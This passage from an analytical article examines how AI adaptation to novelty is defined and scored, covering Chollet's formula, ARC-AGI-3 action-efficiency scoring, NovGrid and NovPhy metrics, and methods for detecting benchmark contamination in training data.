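In an invented case, the shortest adequate solution is 1,000 bits long, and 400 of those bits are still missing given the shortest training solution. Two systems reach the same skill, and the value and skill terms are both 1.

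| | Few built-in rules | Many built-in rules |
|---|---|---|
| Bits still missing, given the initial system as well | 350 | 50 |
| Developer-aware difficulty | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Priors | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Experience | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Contribution | 0.35 / 0.7 = 0.5 | 0.05 / 0.9 ≈ 0.056 |

The system with few built-in rules scores nine times as high, although it needed three times as much experience. Built-in knowledge lowers the score both by reducing the difficulty and by increasing the priors.

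A language model's pretraining data counts as priors if we take the pretrained model as the initial system, and as experience if we take the untrained network. The score may differ between the two, but in both cases dense coverage of the task in that data lowers the score, as it should if we want to separate adaptation from coverage.

Some researchers deny that intelligence requires learning. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) considers a language model with fixed weights and no randomness that consistently gives correct answers about some concept. The model can't learn, but the paper counts it as intelligent within that domain and treats Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency as a separate dimension. This disagreement over the word "intelligence" matters little for claims about adaptability, because the model's correct answers, however useful, are not evidence that it could acquire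 a new skill.

### What nobody can compute

No program can calculate H(s) for every string. Finding a program that outputs s proves that H(s) is at most that program's length, but there is no general way to prove that a shorter one doesn't exist. Every quantity in Chollet's formula depends on H, so nobody can use the formula to calculate the intelligence of a real system.

Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, adds an objection that would apply even if H were computable. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the choice of language can greatly change generalisation difficulty, which is a ratio of lengths. Theorists often disregard this choice because it changes H by at most a constant, however long the string, but the constant can be large. In Gurevich's example, one language gives a task a difficulty of 1/100, which makes it trivial. Another language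 adds 1,000,000 to both lengths, which raises the ratio for the same task to 1,000,001/1,000,100, almost exactly the maximum of 1.

Gurevich concedes that people could agree on a single language with as little built-in information as possible, but points out that H would still be uncomputable and that no computable function stays within a fixed distance of it. His example is extreme, and the choice between ordinary languages would matter less for very long solutions. But small puzzles have short solutions, and a translator between two languages can easily be longer than a program that fetches a key.

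He concludes that the mathematics inspired Chollet's approach but is not its foundation. Chollet partly anticipates this in his 2019 paper, where he presents the formula as a guide for research rather than the one true definition of intelligence, and calls for a computable approximation. He accepts that fully quantifying prior knowledge would be impractical, and recommends comparing only systems whose priors are sufficiently similar. He also lists as a weakness of the first ARC benchmark that it has no measure of generalisation difficulty.

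When Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about Chollet's definition, Valiant raised a different problem. He asked which real-world phenomenon the model describes, since "intelligence" covers too much for any model to match it well. Better mathematics is less help with this question, which needs evidence that a system with a high score also copes with new tasks elsewhere. Chollet acknowledges that he had not yet established this for ARC.

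Later researchers have looked for quantities they can estimate. *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (2023) defines difficulty as the amount of inductive bias a model's designer has to supply, beyond what the training data provide, to reach a target error. Inductive bias is the set of built-in preferences that lead a learner to choose one solution over others that fit the data equally well. The estimate uses properties of real data, such as the margin between classes and the number of dimensions along which the inputs vary.

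*Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (2024) calculates a similar quantity within a chosen set of possible models. A task requires less inductive bias if the set contains only convolutional networks, a design often used for images, because choosing that set already supplies some of the bias. The choice of set therefore has a similar effect to the choice of language in Gurevich's example. These measures are more practical than Chollet's, but the difficulty they assign to a task still depends on such choices.

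### Comparing programs

*ARC-AGI-3*, a benchmark of small interactive games that come without instructions, requires each game to be new compared with existing video games and with the other games in the set. It compares games within the set using a rough test based on program length. Two games are considered too similar if a single program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together.

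The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from the designers. Suppose the solutions to two games are 500 lines each and share 400 lines. A combined program needs the 400 shared lines and 100 more for each game.

two separate solutions = 500 + 500 = 1,000 lines

combined program = 400 + 100 + 100 = 600 lines

The combined program is 40% shorter, so the games count as distinct, even though 80% of each solution also appears in the other. Chollet's measure can also compare two tasks by the fraction of the second solution that is missing once we have the first. Using lines as a rough substitute for bits, that fraction is 100 / 500, a generalisation difficulty of only 0.2.

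The test is even more lenient with the shortest possible programs. Let a and b be the lengths of the shortest solutions to the two games, and J the length of the shortest program that solves both. Since that program solves each game, J can't be less than either a or b.

J ≥ the larger of a and b ≥ (a + b) / 2

The test rejects the pair only if J ≤ (a + b) / 2. This can happen only if a, b and J are all equal, so that a single program of the same length solves either game. The test therefore rejects only pairs of games with practically identical requirements. If a 900-line solution to one game contains the whole 100-line solution to the other, the combined program is 10% shorter than the two solutions together, and the pair passes even though the smaller game adds nothing new.

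Real programs are rarely as short as possible, so the result depends on how well somebody wrote them. Suppose two careful solutions take 300 lines each and a combined program takes 450. The combined program is 25% shorter than the two together, and the games pass. If wordier solutions took 500 lines each, the same combined program would be 55% shorter, and the games would fail. The test also wrongly rejects two games with quite different rules as too similar if a general search program is the shortest solution to both.

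Dividing the number of shared lines by the length of the shorter solution would catch more near-copies. This gives 80% for the two 500-line solutions and 100% for the small game inside the large one. The designers' version is still useful for removing obvious duplicates, and they claim only that pairs that fail are likely to be too similar. But passing is weak evidence of novelty. The test also compares the games only with one another, so a game unlike all the others in the set may closely resemble something in a model's training data.

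### Novelty for an observer

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) define novelty by what an observer can predict. A system produces a sequence of artefacts, such as aircraft designs, research papers or successive versions of a game-playing agent. The observer studies the artefacts up to time t and then predicts the one at a later time T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is.

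The system shows novelty if, for every t and every T after t, there is a still later time T′ with

expected ℓ(t, T′) > expected ℓ(t, T)

Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended for an observer if it has two properties, novelty and learnability. Novelty requires that if the observer stops learning at time t, there will always be a later artefact that it predicts even less well, though the errors don't have to grow at every step. Learnability requires that studying a longer history improves the observer's predictions of any given artefact.

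Suppose an observer watches a series of new games. If she stops learning after game 10, she mispredicts 20% of the frames in game 11 and 45% in game 30. If she keeps learning until game 29, she mispredicts 25% in game 30. The rise from 20% to 45% is a sign of novelty, and the drop from 45% to 25% with more learning is a sign of learnability, though the full definition requires these patterns to hold throughout the sequence.

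Learnability matters because prediction error alone would make noise look interesting. A television that shows random static stops being novel once the observer has learned that every pattern is equally likely. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary new kinds of noise, it may still surprise her, but the earlier kinds don't help her predict the next one. Similarly, a door in the grid world that opened at random would be a poor test of adaptation, because an agent could not learn when to try it.

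The result depends on the observer. In Hughes and colleagues' illustration, a mouse finds a series of aircraft designs novel but can't learn from them, an engineering student finds them both novel and learnable, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace finds nothing new. An evaluator can measure the observer's errors even if the observer notices nothing unusual. In Boult and colleagues' framework, by contrast, an input is novel to the agent only if the agent flags it or fails to place it.

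Hughes and colleagues respond to the worry that defining novelty relative to an observer makes it subjective. They argue that novelty can be measured once the observer is fixed, and that researchers can test how well human observers predict the system. They also suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree, if their predictions come to approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable explanation and favours shorter ones. That wouldn't help much with a benchmark, because Solomonoff induction is uncomputable and observers who would agree after a very long history could still differ greatly over the first few games.

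Their other version of the definition uses compression and is easier to connect with Chollet's. It replaces prediction error with the length of the code the observer needs to describe an artefact, given the history so far. This length resembles H(s₁ | s₂), except that it depends on the observer's own method of compression instead of the best possible one. An evaluator can therefore measure it, at least when the observer is a model whose predictions are accessible.

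However, Hughes and colleagues define novelty for a sequence, so the definition needs adapting for a single test, because one game is neither novel nor familiar by itself. An evaluator could use a model's prediction error on that one game, but would have to decide which errors matter. An agent in a purple room might badly mispredict the colour of the tiles and still know exactly what to do. Hughes and colleagues use the loss function to specify which errors matter, and it must be fixed without knowledge of the system. In their example, a student can ignore the font of a research paper and concentrate on its method.

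The result of the program-length test can also differ from an observer's judgement. The two games that share 400 lines pass the test, but an observer who had mastered one would probably find much of the other predictable.

### People as the reference

Since nobody can calculate the difficulty of a task, benchmark designers often test tasks on people. Chollet planned to estimate the generalisation difficulty of each ARC task from the performance of many human subjects. *ARC-AGI-3* compares a general-purpose model with a person who walks into the testing centre for the first time. Ten members of the public tried each game without instructions, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level.

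The games are new to these people in the sense that they have never played them. But the designers deliberately built them from ideas that people already have. Chollet's source for these is Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology that credits humans with innate assumptions about objects, agents, small numbers and space. Objects persist when something hides them, for example, and don't pass through one another. *ARC-AGI-3* also excludes letters, numerals, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". (The *Door Key* rooms would break these rules, because they contain a picture of a key.)

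A person who sees a block slide across the screen and stop at a wall understands much of an unfamiliar game at once, because they have experience with physical objects. The model has no such experience, but it may have been trained on thousands of descriptions of puzzle games and the code for many of them. The same game can therefore be more novel to the person in some respects and to the model in others.

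Under Chollet's formula, a game has the same developer-aware difficulty for a person and a model only if both bring the same amount of relevant information to it. The fact that neither has played the game doesn't show that they do. Suppose the game's solution is 1,000 bits long and there are no training situations. If the person arrives with 700 of the relevant bits and the model with 400, the difficulty is 0.3 for the person and 0.6 for the model. If the model's developers had trained it on thousands of similar games, it might arrive with 900 bits, and the difficulty for it would be 0.1. These numbers are made up, and nobody knows the real ones.

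Chollet tries to deal with this by requiring similar priors. Under his rule, a system with more extensive priors than the test assumes should not take it, and a system with fewer is at a disadvantage. Language models probably fit both descriptions. They have far more knowledge of text and code than the test assumes, and may have a weaker grasp of how objects move when they receive only a grid of colours.

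The human side of the comparison is also uncertain. Chollet acknowledges that the exact content of innate human knowledge is an open problem and that ARC may not capture it correctly. His 2019 list of such knowledge includes counting and simple arithmetic, which the list in *ARC-AGI-3* leaves out. Gurevich quotes research that suggests a possible fifth system of innate knowledge, for representing social partners. Many adults have also learned from other games that levels get harder and that it helps to click on things, and removing letters and pictures of flowers from a test doesn't remove what they have learned.

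It is also unclear who a person's "developer" is. When Chollet applies developer-aware generalisation to humans, he compares a situation with what earlier humans encountered as the species evolved. They constantly encountered falling and hidden objects, but never a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells. Whether a game on such a grid is new by this standard depends on whether we judge it by its content or its format.

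"Humans can solve it" also needs a more precise definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which proposes criteria for judging definitions of artificial general intelligence, points out that the threshold depends on whether "humans" means the median adult, the well-educated adult, the domain expert or the whole human population. Each task in the first ARC benchmark had been solved by at least one of three people with high IQs, and each game in *ARC-AGI-3* had been completed by at least two of ten members of the public. Neither result implies that a typical person could solve the whole set.

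Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, argues that existing definitions of intelligence are too human-centred for fair comparisons with AI. One of his requirements is that the terms in a definition mean the same thing for humans and AI. "Memory" fails this requirement because we can add memory to a computer in a way that has no human equivalent. "Experience" arguably has the same problem. An evaluator can count the moves a person and a model make in a game, but has no common unit for comparing the person's childhood with the model's pretraining.

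How much people's head start matters depends on the claim. An employer who wants to know whether a model can take over unfamiliar work from a person can compare their results directly, because the person's head start is part of what the model has to match. The same goes for ARC Prize's definition of general intelligence, which uses human efficiency as its standard. The human results also show that the games can be solved on a first attempt, so a model's failure does not mean the task was impossible. But if the claim is that people learn more from the same information, their head start could also explain the difference in scores.

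Evaluators could measure part of that head start with the approach of Hughes and colleagues. They could show people and models the opening frames of a game, before either group has learned the rules, and ask them to predict what each action will do. If people predicted much better than models, the game would be less novel to people by this measure. Evaluators could then compare scores on the games that both groups predicted about equally well. This wouldn't show whether people's advantage came from evolution, childhood or other video games, and it would miss any knowledge that becomes useful only later in the game.

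## How adaptation is scored

Once evaluators have decided what counts as novel, and for whom, they have to score how an agent behaves after the change. They may want to know whether the agent notices the change, how far its performance drops, how fast it recovers and at what level it settles. Most scores measure only one or two of these.

### Drop, recovery and final performance

Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of ordinary grid-world rooms. Then the keys stop working, and both success rates fall to 20%. The fast learner climbs steadily to 80% over the next 20 episodes and stays there. The slow learner takes 80 episodes to make the same climb. On a graph of success against time, both curves drop by the same amount and level off at the same height, but the slow learner's curve rises more gradually.

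The drop is 70 points for both agents, and both have a final performance of 80%. Their average success over the first 100 episodes separates them. Each agent averages 50% during its climb, so

fast learner = (20 × 50% + 80 × 80%) / 100 = 74%

slow learner = (80 × 50% + 20 × 80%) / 100 = 56%

This average depends on the length of the test. Over 1,000 episodes, the two agents average 79.4% and 77.6%, so the gap shrinks to 1.8 percentage points. The average also doesn't show how performance changed over time. An agent that fell only to 74% and stayed there would tie with the fast learner over 100 episodes without adapting.

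Balloch and colleagues built four separate measures into NovGrid:

- Resilience is how well the agent does in the changed environment before it adapts, minus how well a random agent does there.
- One-shot adaptive performance is how well the agent does after one episode in the changed environment.
- Adaptive efficiency is the number of interactions the agent needs before its performance levels off again, so a lower number is better.
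- Asymptotic adaptive performance is the level at which the agent settles, minus the random agent's performance.

Resilience here means the level an agent's performance falls to, regardless of the size of the drop. An agent that falls from 90% to 20% is therefore as resilient as one that falls from 30% to 20%.

The measures were tested on a standard reinforcement-learning agent in a small room with one door and two keys. After 500,000 steps of training, the two keys swapped roles. Resilience was 0.0531. The random agent earned nothing, so this number is the old policy's reward in the changed room. The agent's performance was 0.22 after one episode and levelled off at about 0.8, lower than before the change, after roughly 300,000 further steps. The agent was very slow to learn that the other key works, which the final figure alone would not show.

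Some changes cause no drop in performance even when the agent fails to adapt. If a locked door becomes an unlocked one, an agent that never explores can keep fetching the key and perform as well as before. Balloch and colleagues call this a shortcut novelty, because the best solution has become shorter. *NovelGridworlds*, by Goel, Tatiya and colleagues, includes an axe that doubles what the agent collects when it breaks an object. An agent that ignores the axe performs as well as before, but worse than it could have with the axe.

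### Noticing and reacting

Pinto, Renz and colleagues, in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, describe a protocol and measures like those used in SAIL-ON programme evaluations. A trial is a sequence of tasks. The first tasks come from the ordinary distribution, and after some point all tasks come from a changed one. Nobody tells the agent when this happens. It attempts each task once and reports its estimate of the probability that the distribution has changed. The evaluators reset the agent after every trial so that it can't carry over what it learned.

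An agent correctly detects the change in a trial if it raises the alarm after the change and never before it. Pinto and colleagues report the percentage of trials in which this happens and, for those trials, the average number of changed tasks the agent misses before detecting the change. Ordinary accuracy can be misleading. In their experiments with Angry Birds, one agent never correctly detected a certain change and had an accuracy of 16%, while another correctly detected a different change in 54% of trials and had an accuracy of 14%.

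For the agent's reaction, they recommend two ratios:

comparison with a baseline = agent's late score / (baseline's late score + agent's late score)

improvement = agent's late score / (agent's early score + agent's late score)

The early score is the average over the first few tasks after the change, and the late score is the average over the last few. In the experiments, each score covered 10 of the 100 changed tasks. A value of 0.5 means the two scores are equal.

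Another measure compares the agent's score after the change with the baseline's score before it, but this mostly reflects whether the change made the game easier or harder. For one change that made the game much harder, agent B scored 0.12 on this measure. When compared with the baseline on the same changed tasks, it scored 0.74, meaning its game score was nearly three times the baseline's.

The improvement ratio shows whether an agent got better, but it is a poor way to rank agents. With early and late scores taken over ten episodes, the fast learner in the made-up example would score 0.70 and the slow learner 0.77, because the slow learner did worse at the start. A ratio of 0.5 is also ambiguous because, as Pinto and colleagues point out, the agent may have adjusted immediately or not at all.

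Agent B's improvement ratio in the harder game was 0.50. Pinto and colleagues conclude from its lead over the baseline that it had adapted. However, their detection results show that it missed an average of 8.3 changed tasks before it reported this change. If it had started to adapt only then, it should have done worse on its first ten tasks than on its last ten. It may have adapted before its confidence was high enough for it to report the change, but it seems at least as likely that the way it already played suited the harder game. Comparing it with the baseline can't show which explanation is right, because the baseline was the average of three other competition programs, which differed from agent B in many ways besides their ability to adapt.

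Noticing a change and coping with it are also separate abilities. Agent A correctly detected the same change in 84% of trials but scored zero on the changed tasks. People sometimes adapt without noticing the change. When Gamage and colleagues strengthened an upward air current in one type of NovPhy task, players adapted equally well whether or not they had noticed the difference.

### Comparison agents

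Evaluators can estimate how much of an agent's score does not depend on adaptation by testing the matched non-adaptive copy described earlier, which has the same training but cannot change during the test. If the agent adapts by updating its weights, they can make this copy by freezing them. In the CartPole experiment with altered gravity, an agent that could not adapt did as well as it had before the change, so maintaining performance did not require adaptation.

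To create a control for a language model that adapts in context, evaluators have to remove its memory or its feedback. Freezing the weights would change nothing, because they are already fixed. Evaluators could erase the history before each turn, or keep the history but hide the results of the agent's attempts, such as whether a door opened.

Removing memory can also cause problems when every key works, because an agent may need to remember which corners of a room it has searched. The evaluators should therefore test the copy without memory in ordinary rooms as well. The following success rates are invented.

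| | Ordinary rooms | Dead-key rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 95% | 70% |
| Copy without memory | 90% | 25% |

Without its memory, the agent scores 5 points lower in ordinary rooms and 45 points lower in dead-key rooms. So roughly 40 of the 45 points come from using memory to deal with the change, and the other 5 probably come from memory's everyday uses.

A third comparison supplies a ceiling. Evaluators train an agent of the same design directly on the changed environment and see how well it does. If it succeeds in 85% of dead-key rooms, the full agent has covered

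(70 − 25) / (85 − 25) = 75%

of the distance between not adapting and having trained for the change. If the copy without memory had scored 65%, the same 70% would cover only a quarter of the distance. (The ceiling is approximate, since experience of ordinary rooms could help an agent do better than one that had trained only on the changed ones.)

It can be hard to tell whether an agent adapted poorly or the environment became harder without knowing the best score possible after the change. In NovGrid's test with two keys, the agent's performance before the change is a reasonable substitute, because swapping the keys doesn't alter the best possible reward. The final reward of 0.8 therefore looks like incomplete adaptation.

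### Results from NovPhy

NovPhy includes the first of these controls. Gamage and colleagues trained their learning agents on the normal tasks for each combination of novelty and physical scenario. They then gave each agent 40 trials. Each trial had between 1 and 40 normal tasks, followed by 40 novel ones. They told the learning agents when the novelty began, so these results measure adaptation separately from detection. The old solution did not work in the novel tasks.

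One of the agents, DQN, estimates the value of each possible shot and picks the shot with the highest estimate. Its offline version never changes after training, while its online version keeps training during the novel tasks. A third version adds NAPPING, a component designed for adapting to novelty. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each version passed in the second half of the novel sequence, averaged over the five scenarios. The human figures come from 47 volunteers, none of them experienced players, and cover the last two of the four novel tasks in each trial.

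| Novelty | Offline | Online | With NAPPING | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs or blocks in a new colour | 65 | 66 | 79 | 95 |
| A fan that blows objects sideways | 6 | 21 | 73 | 85 |
| Stronger upward air current | 7 | 13 | 56 | 78 |
| Magnetic wooden objects | 10 | 24 | 75 | 69 |
| Air current pushes down instead of up | 7 | 9 | 45 | 78 |
| A storm after the first bird | 27 | 21 | 21 | 76 |
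| Slingshot on the other side | 0 | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| Inverted gravity | 0 | 0 | 1 | 92 |

The agent with NAPPING scored highest on the new colours, at 79%, but the offline version passed 65% of those tasks without adapting. The fan is much better evidence of adaptation, because the offline version passed only 6% and NAPPING raised that by 67 points. Continuing to train the network helped far less. Neither method helped with the storm, and the small falls in score are within the reported uncertainty.

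With magnetic objects, the agent with NAPPING did better than people, but it had practised on 20 novel tasks before this measurement began, compared with two for people. Gamage and colleagues note that the agent had not reached the human level after as many tasks as people received.

The zeros in the last two rows are harder to interpret. The agents aimed with a ready-made trajectory planner designed for the normal game, and Gamage and colleagues blame this planner for the failures. The human results show that the tasks can be solved, but not that an agent with this planner could solve them. An agent trained under inverted gravity with the same planner would presumably fail as well. If so, we could not expect any agent with this planner to score much above zero, and the failures would tell us little about how well these agents adapt. An agent that shot at random passed 3% of the inverted-gravity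 tasks, more than any of the trained agents.

### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

The games in *ARC-AGI-3* have no ordinary phase before a change, so there is no drop to measure. The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, counts the actions the agent takes on each level, including those it spends exploring. Reasoning and other internal steps are free. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a actions, then

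level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

An unfinished level scores zero. Each game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, and can't exceed the finished levels' share of the total weight. The benchmark score is the average of all game scores.

In a five-level game, the weights add up to 15. An agent that finishes every level with twice the human number of actions scores (1/2)² = 25% on each, so its game score is 25%. An agent that finishes only the first three levels, at human efficiency, scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%. The second agent ranks higher although it never finished the two hardest levels. Without the square, the first agent would score 50% and come out ahead. (Real games in the benchmark have at least six levels. With six, the second agent would score 6/21, or about 29%.)

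To limit costs, the evaluators stop an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the effect on scores as negligible, because finishing at that limit earns only 4% of the credit for the level. However, an agent must finish each level to reach the next. Suppose an agent would match human efficiency on every level of a five-level game except the second, where it needs six times the human number of actions. The limit reduces its score from 87% to 7%. A test of adaptation should be able to register a slow start followed by a full recovery.

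The scoring rules have changed since the launch. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the human baseline in March 2026 was the second-best of ten first-time players, and a level score could not exceed 100%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* records that on 14 April the baseline became the median player and the cap rose to 115%. The current text of *ARC-AGI-3* contains the April rules, although its title page still has a March date.

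ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the changes. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the lowest possible action count unattainable, which mattered a great deal because the baseline was so strict. And a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one could still score below 100%. ARC Prize says the changes together add about half a percentage point to scores.

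The median here includes only players who finished the level. With four or five finishers, the baseline is the third-best result. Only 2 of the 12 people who played the public game sp80 completed it, so by this rule the baseline for its last level would be the slower of their two results.

The printed formula also allows scores above the stated cap. It limits the ratio to 1.15 and then squares it, so a level can score up to 1.15² = 1.3225, or 132%. The text of *ARC-AGI-3* gives a maximum of 115%, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* also caps a level's score at 1.15. The intended formula is therefore probably min(1.15, (h / a)²). Under the old cap of 1, capping before or after squaring gave the same result, since 1² is 1.

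The difference between a 115% cap and a 132% cap can affect which agents get a perfect score. Suppose an agent reaches the cap on the first four levels of a five-level game. It can still score 100% for the game if it uses about 20% more actions than the human baseline on the last level under the 115% cap, or about 68% more under the 132% cap. A score of 100% therefore does not guarantee human efficiency on every level under either cap, although ARC Prize describes it that way.

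### When the agent already knows the game

Counting actions is a good way to penalise brute force. An agent that tries everything and takes 100 actions on a level with a baseline of 10 scores 1% for that level. But an agent that already knows this kind of game can also score well, because it needs few actions.

Suppose someone who knows the rules can finish a level in 12 actions, but the human baseline is 20 because people first spend 8 actions finding out what the controls do. One agent also explores for 8 actions, works out the rules and finishes in 20 actions total, which earns 100%. Another agent has trained on thousands of similar games, so it recognises the rules immediately and finishes in 12. Its score reaches the cap, which is above 100%, even though it learned less during the test.

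ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on every public game without learning anything. It replays recorded human play, which is efficient enough to earn the full score.

Most of ARC Prize's safeguards are outside the scoring formula. It tests models on private games that differ from the public ones, and its official leaderboard aims to exclude systems built or specially trained for the benchmark. It also compares only first runs, which it says is meant "to measure learning efficiency, not memorization". This rules out earlier practice on the same game, though a model could still have practised on similar ones.

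Evaluators could learn more by letting each agent replay the level with its memory of the first attempt. The agent that explored should need about 12 actions instead of 20, while the agent that recognised the mechanism would still need 12. *ARC-AGI-3* makes a similar comparison for people, and treats the gap between the best first run and the shortest known solution as the extra actions needed to explore and learn the rules.

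Even if an agent needs far fewer actions on the second run, its training may have covered the mechanism. An agent that had practised twenty kinds of mechanism might spend its first 8 actions finding out which one it was facing, and its action counts on both runs could match those of an agent that worked out an entirely unfamiliar mechanism. To tell the two apart, evaluators would need to know what each agent had met in training.

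## Whether a model has already seen something like the test

Evaluators can check whether a system's training covered a test by searching the training data for similar material, retraining the system without that material, or changing the task so that a remembered answer would be wrong.

### Searching for copies

In the simplest search, developers look for text in the training data that is identical to text in the benchmark questions. They delete passages that share, for example, a run of 13 words or a string of 50 characters with a question. A long match is strong evidence that the training data include the question, but changing a few words is enough to prevent a match.

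*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises. One item asks for a function that turns a list of lists into a single flat list, and its reference solution keeps a stack of the lists it still has to process. A training document contains a function that does the same job by calling itself on each inner list. The two functions have little wording in common, but a model that learned from the training document could solve the MBPP item.

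Spiesberger and colleagues call a document a semantic duplicate if it states the same task as the test item, states a more general task, or supplies the key idea of the solution. To test whether standard filters catch semantic duplicates, they collected pairs of test items and duplicates and applied developers' published filtering methods. The table gives the share of pairs that each filter removed for MBPP and for CodeForces, a set of programming competition problems.

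| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 13-word overlap, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| 50-character match, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists other material that can remain after developers delete the exact questions, including discussions of them, partial solutions, text distilled from other models and synthetic data. Exact matching also misses lookalike tasks, which developers generate in the style of a benchmark, for the same reason it misses paraphrases. These tasks can follow the same underlying rules as the test items without sharing any of their text.

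### Searching by meaning

A search by meaning can find some of what exact matching misses. A model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar content have similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings, a and b, is

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, when drawn as arrows, and 0 if they are at right angles.

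Two texts can have similar embeddings just because they are about the same topic. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore used embeddings only to shortlist pairs, then had a language model judge each one. They searched about 260 gigabytes of text from the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data. The search covered all the data from the later stages of training and a random 1% of the pretraining data.

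They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP item and for 76% of CodeForces problems, but none for MuSR, a set of story-based reasoning puzzles. They also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set, which consists of logic puzzles, in the data for Olmo's reinforcement learning. The Olmo team has since fixed this error.

The CodeForces figure is uncertain. Spiesberger and colleagues call it a lower bound, because they checked only the closest matches and their judge missed some real duplicates. But a problem counts as duplicated if the judge accepts even one of 100 or more candidates, so false positives can inflate the figure. If the judge wrongly accepted 1 pair in 100, and its errors were independent, it would find a "duplicate" for 63% of problems that had none. When they compared the judge with human labels, it accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs.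 A stronger model then reviewed the accepted pairs, which presumably removed many of the false positives. The MBPP result is more reliable, because about 40% of the shortlisted pairs were duplicates.

Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models, because the developers don't publish it. They can test whether a model has memorised a benchmark item, but these tests usually depend on exact wording and would probably not detect that the model had trained on a paraphrase. A model's output occasionally contains a clue, such as the signs of ARC data in Gemini 3's reasoning. Researchers can avoid the problem by training small models from scratch on a controlled set of tasks, but these models are much less capable.

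### Which documents influence an answer

A similar document in the training data may have had no effect on the model's answer. Influence estimates address this by asking how the answer would change if a particular document had more or less weight in training. The exact way to find out is to delete the document, train the model again and compare the results, which is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. The usual approximation is

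influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

where θ is the model's weights, L(x, θ) is the training loss on the document and f is the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of a certain answer. The term −∇L is the direction in which the document pushes the weights. H⁻¹ corrects for the curvature of the overall training loss, since the same push moves the weights further in directions where the loss is flat. ∇f then converts the movement of the weights into a change in f. If f is the answer's log-probability, a positive influence means that the document made the answer more likely.

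In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used this method to rank 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers of two models from the company Cohere, one with 7 billion parameters and the other with 35 billion. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 mathematical questions involving two-step arithmetic, linear equations or the slope of a line.

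Ruis and colleagues found the answer to 55% of the smaller model's factual questions, and 30% of the larger model's, in at least one of the 500 most influential documents. For the mathematical questions, they found the answer there only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. Missing answers don't fully explain this difference, because lower-ranked documents contained answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions.

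The most influential documents for the mathematical questions often explained a method. For example, the slope of the line through (3, 5) and (7, 13) is (13 − 5) / (7 − 3) = 2. Documents that gave this procedure, as a formula or as code, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the smaller model's 20 slope questions and all 20 of the larger model's. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers. Ruis and colleagues mostly found no such correlation for control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning.

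They conclude that the models were applying procedures learned from many documents, not retrieving stored answers. This is evidence against the crudest version of the coverage explanation, in which a model repeats an answer from its training data. But it fits a broader version, because the training data demonstrated the method many times. Applying a familiar formula to new numbers is a useful form of generalisation, but it is weak evidence that the model could work out an unfamiliar method.

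The study also examined only a sample of the pretraining data, so the most influential documents may not have been in it. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains their results, partly because the high-ranking documents were so relevant and partly because it would be odd for a model to depend on rare documents for simple sums. They left out the data from fine-tuning, the further training that follows pretraining. The method needs both the model's weights and its training data, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

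### From open models to closed ones

In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) try to draw conclusions about closed models without access to their data. Their benchmark tests whether models that process both images and text can tell if a photograph contains a certain object. The objects are common, such as people and vehicles, but may be incidental to the scene or have an unusual form.

Lin and colleagues chose the items using two models, CLIP and BLIP-2, that score how well a description fits a picture. A pair of photograph and object counts as out-of-distribution if its score is low or another object scores higher. If both models flag the pair, it goes into the hard set. "Out-of-distribution" here therefore means that the picture and word are weakly connected, not that the category is missing from the training data.

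They applied the same selection rules to a collection of training images and estimated how much the selected images overlapped in meaning with the training data of 50 open models. For 49 of the 50 models, the overlap was below 5%, even at the upper end of the confidence interval. From this they infer that the overlap would also be negligible for at least 89% of comparable models.

Next, Lin and colleagues used a statistical test to check that the selected training images and the benchmark items have similar distributions, so that the first result also applies to the benchmark. Finally, they compared accuracy on the hard set with accuracy on ordinary items. Most models' accuracy fell by between 20% and 30%, and GPT-4o's fell by 26%. The closed models' drops were within the range of the open models' drops, so they conclude that the items are out-of-distribution for closed models too.

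The first step treats the 50 models as a random sample, but open models often train on the same public datasets, so they provide less independent evidence than 50 models trained on separate data would. The last step is weaker because a small or half-hidden object is hard to recognise even for a model that has trained on thousands of similar cases, and items with low scores from CLIP and BLIP-2 probably include many such objects. A closed model's accuracy could therefore fall as much as an open model's even if the closed model's training data covered the items well.

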